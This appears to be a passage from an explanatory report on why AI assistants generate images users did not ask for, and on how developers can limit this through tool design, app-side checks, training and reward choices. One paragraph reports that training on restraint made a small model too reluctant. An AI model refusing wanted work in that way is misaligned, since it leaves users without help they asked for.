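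Claude draws its custom visuals with code, so the reasons to turn them off are mainly taste and screen space, rather than concern about invented pictures. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention a way to do this. Anthropic's *How do I enable or disable the artifacts feature?* explains how to turn off artifacts, the longer-lasting documents and small apps that Claude makes. But Anthropic treats artifacts and custom visuals as different features, so turning off artifacts may not remove custom visuals.

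### Rules, preferences and "text only"

A developer who wants to keep the image generator available has to tell the model when to use it. If the developer has defined the image function, the rule can go in its description, for example "Call this only if the user's latest message asks for a picture." OpenAI and OpenRouter list size and quality settings for their built-in image tools, but no setting for the tool's description, so developers who use those tools should put the rule in the developer message.

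The function's input fields could also help. Liu and colleagues found that models made far fewer wrong calls when a tool had a field that the request couldn't fill. An image function could therefore require an exact quotation of the user's request for a picture, and the app could reject the call if the quotation isn't in the user's message. Someone who asks why dough has to rest hasn't written anything that belongs in that field. This idea is untested for image tools, and a model could still quote "why does dough have to rest" as though it were a request for a picture.

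Any new rule in a system prompt should replace the old one, but the apparent GPT-4.5 prompt kept both. The new rule should also mention implied requests. "Make an image only if the user asks for one or is clearly continuing a series" covers the dragon example, while "only if the user asks" might not.

Users can write standing preferences. In ChatGPT these go in Custom Instructions, and ChatGPT's memory may also store them. According to Zon.it, OpenAI warns that such preferences guide the reply but the exact layout may vary. One user complains in *Add Global On/Off Toggles for Canvas and Writing Blocks* that ChatGPT sometimes opened documents even though the user had told it not to in both Custom Instructions and memory. The Venice user had saved rules against images and still got images. These are only two complaints, and the first isn't about images, but both users had used the options the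 product offered and wanted an actual on/off switch.

The most direct way for a user to prevent unrequested images is to prohibit them in the message itself. This worked for one of the Gemini users who complained and failed for another. In *Issue with unwanted image generation triggering (Nano Banana) during prompt engineering*, the user says that unwanted pictures fill the model's context, after which the chat slows down and Gemini forgets the earlier discussion sooner. If that is right, Gemini may also forget the instruction not to draw.

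Experiments on whether a prohibition stops a model from generating images are hard to find, but related tests give some reason for concern. XAgent often used tools needlessly despite an instruction not to. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested several conversational skills, including whether models keep following an instruction from the first message. The best of the leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed only 41.4% of the tests.

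*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that performance on six kinds of task fell by an average of 39% when the user's instructions came over several messages instead of all at once. Models often attempted a full answer too early and then relied on it too heavily. This resembles Gemini's reported tendency to generate images while the user was still discussing the details. Current models are much more capable than those in either study, so their failure rates are probably lower.

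Even a low failure rate adds up over a long conversation. If a model follows "no images" on 99% of turns and its failures are independent, the chance of 50 turns without an unwanted image is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 99.9% per turn, it is about 95%. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more users would see no unwanted images, while a few would be annoyed by them repeatedly.

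When a user has ruled out images, an app can help by repeating that instruction next to each new message, so that the model doesn't have to retrieve it from much earlier in the conversation. But if the app has detected the instruction, it could just remove the image generation tool.

### Training a model to leave the tool alone

Training could improve the judgment that all the instructions depend on. Developers can show a model examples where the right action is to reply without a tool, or they can reward it for choosing correctly.

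Training on examples of restraint can make a model too reluctant, as happened with the small model that Ross and colleagues trained. Shi and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using matched pairs of possible and impossible edits. The two studies involved quite different tasks, so the pairing may not fully explain the better result, but it is still a sensible way to teach an assistant when not to draw. For example, "Describe a Viking ship for my novel" should be paired with "Draw a Viking ship for my novel", so that the model doesn't learn to avoid pictures of ships.

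The pairs should also include earlier pictures and prohibitions. ChatUMM's constructed conversations always ended with an image. Ending half of a training set's illustrated conversations with a question that calls for a text answer would teach the model that even after ten pictures in a row, the next reply doesn't have to be a picture.

Rewards need similar care. A small penalty for each call worked well in Zeng and colleagues' mathematics experiments. A penalty on every image would also make a model draw less, but it would do so even when the user wanted the picture. Suppose the model earns 1 for choosing what the user wanted and 0 otherwise, and loses c for each image. If the probability that the user wants an image is p, an image earns p − c on average and text earns 1 − p. The model does better by drawing when:

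p > (1 + c) / 2

With no penalty, the threshold is 0.5. With a penalty of 0.5, it is 0.75, and with a penalty of 1 or more, the model should never draw. If a developer penalizes only unwanted images (by a) and missed requests (by b), the threshold is the usual a / (a + b), which the developer can set anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone must then judge whether the user wanted each image, which is harder than counting calls. If the judges see only the reply, they may reward a pretty picture that the user never wanted.

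Hindustan Times reported that GPT-6 was trained in when to use plain text. That is the right skill to target, but OpenAI gave no figures for it. The training concerned the design of a whole reply, so it may not have done much to improve the narrower decision of whether to call an image generator.

### Why safety filters let unwanted pictures through

Image generators already have several layers of filters, which might also be used to catch unwanted pictures. According to OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks the request before it goes to the generator. A second model then checks the text and any pictures that go into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

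All of these checks are for detecting violations of OpenAI's policies, such as its rules on sexual or violent content, and they seem to work well. On prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden pictures, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst (since replaced by Images 2.6) made a safe picture 77.0% of the time, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% got through. But a picture of dough under a cloth breaks no policy, so it would pass every check even if the user had asked for an explanation of yeast and not a picture.

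A filter that checks only the prompt and the picture can't determine whether the user wanted the picture, because both can be identical either way. That depends on the conversation. OpenAI trains its monitor to reason about "prompt intent", but in a safety filter that presumably means whether someone is trying to get a harmful picture. A check on the finished picture would also come too late to save the cost of generating it or most of the waiting time.

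A developer could add a separate check before generation, using a small model to predict from the conversation and the proposed prompt whether the user would expect a picture next. If the check blocked 80% of unwanted pictures and 5% of wanted ones, the 95 wanted and 57 unwanted images in the earlier example would drop to about 90 and 11. The unwanted share would fall from 37.5% to about 11%.

At GPT-6 Luna's prices, having a second model read a 1,600-token conversation to check the request costs less than a fiftieth of a cent, while a picture costs 5 cents. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first, as the results of *OverAct* suggest. If both treat "create a character" as a request for a portrait, the check won't prevent the unrequested image.

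### A homework helper that draws on request

Suppose a company is building a homework helper for 12-year-olds that should explain things in writing and draw a diagram only when a pupil asks. Leaving out the image generator would make diagrams impossible, and a rule in the developer message would sometimes fail, so the company could combine several controls.

The chat model gets one function, propose_diagram, in place of a built-in image tool. The function requires a description of the diagram and a quotation of the pupil's request from their latest message. Ordinary code in the app then handles the call. If the quotation isn't in the message, the app ignores the call. If the quotation contains a clear picture word, such as "draw", "diagram" or "sketch", the app makes the diagram at once. Otherwise, it shows a "Draw a diagram" button below the written answer.

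The developer message tells the model to answer fully in text in every case, so a pupil who ignores the button still has an explanation. (The app could draw many of its diagrams with code, which is better for accurate labels. The controls would be the same.)

Suppose a pupil types "make a summary" after a long explanation of photosynthesis. The model should write the summary without calling the image function, and the function's description can include this example. If the model misreads "make" and calls the function anyway, quoting "make a summary", the quotation passes the first check because it is genuine. But it contains no picture word, so the pupil gets the summary and a button they didn't need.

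The right reply to "can you show me?" depends on what came before. If the pupil has just read about how air moves through the lungs, a diagram would probably help. If the pupil asked how to solve 3x + 5 = 20, they most likely want to see the steps, and the model should write them out. This is why "show" isn't on the list of picture words. For the lungs, the model explains the path of the air again in simpler words and calls the function, and the pupil can tap the button to get the diagram. If they type "yes" instead, the app should treat that as a tap.

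The message "no pictures, please" contains the word "pictures", so a mistaken call could pass both checks and produce a diagram. To prevent this, the app must check for prohibitions before the model runs. When it finds "no pictures", "text only" or "don't draw", it removes propose_diagram from the tools the model may call, using the list of allowed tools if the helper also has a calculator. It also shows a "Pictures off" label that the pupil can tap to undo this.

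The function stays off in later messages, so the model can't produce a diagram even if it stops following the prohibition 30 messages later. But the helper also can't comply if the pupil then types "draw the heart". The new request should override the old one, so the app turns the function back on when a message contains a picture word and no prohibition. "Describe the picture in my textbook" would turn it back on too. The model would still have to call the function to produce a diagram, but the guarantee is weaker. A stricter app could require the pupil to tap the label to turn the function back on.

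A simple word list will miss some messages. A pupil who writes "dibuja el corazón" ("draw the heart") gets a button where an English speaker would have got a diagram, and the list might also miss an instruction in Spanish not to draw. The company could add more languages, or have a small model classify the message. Pupils who misspell a request will also have to tap the button, which will happen fairly often with 12-year-olds.

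### Too many pictures or too many questions

Each of these designs trades some errors for others. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 messages to the helper call for a diagram, and that the model proposes diagrams for 95 of those and for 57 of the other messages. Suppose also that 78 of the 95 correct proposals and three of the 57 wrong ones quote a picture word. The table compares designs, assuming that a pupil loses 35 seconds to an unwanted picture, 17 seconds to a missed request, three seconds to a tap, and one second to an ignored button.

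| Design | Unwanted pictures | Missed requests | Buttons shown | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image tool | 0 | 100 | 0 | Depends on where pupils go for a diagram |
| The model draws whenever it likes | 57 | 5 | 0 | 35 minutes |
| A button before every diagram | 0 | 5 | 152 | 7 minutes |
| A button only when the request is unclear | 3 | 5 | 71 | 5 minutes |

All the numbers are invented, but the large gap between the second row and the two below it would remain under quite different assumptions, because recovering from an unwanted picture takes much longer than ignoring a button. The last two rows are close enough that a button before every diagram would be the better choice if the word list let through seven or more unwanted pictures instead of three.

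Buttons are also easier on the pupil than questions in the text. When a model ends every explanation with "Would you like a diagram?", the pupil has to read the question each time, or listen to it if they use a screen reader. If the model asks before answering, the pupil has to reply before getting any help. The helper should therefore answer first, and ask in words only when it can't tell what the pupil needs explained.

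None of the designs helps with the five missed requests, because the model never proposed those diagrams. A permanent "Draw" button beside the message box would let the pupil ask for a diagram without relying on the model to propose one. The company could also make the model propose diagrams more often, since a wrong proposal now usually wastes one second instead of 35.

The buttons would also give the company data it otherwise lacks. A tap shows that a pupil wanted the diagram, and an ignored button suggests, less reliably, that they didn't. After a few thousand messages, the company could see which phrases lead to taps and adjust its word list. If 95% of pupils who type "can you show me?" after a biology answer tap the button, the helper can start drawing that diagram without waiting for a tap.
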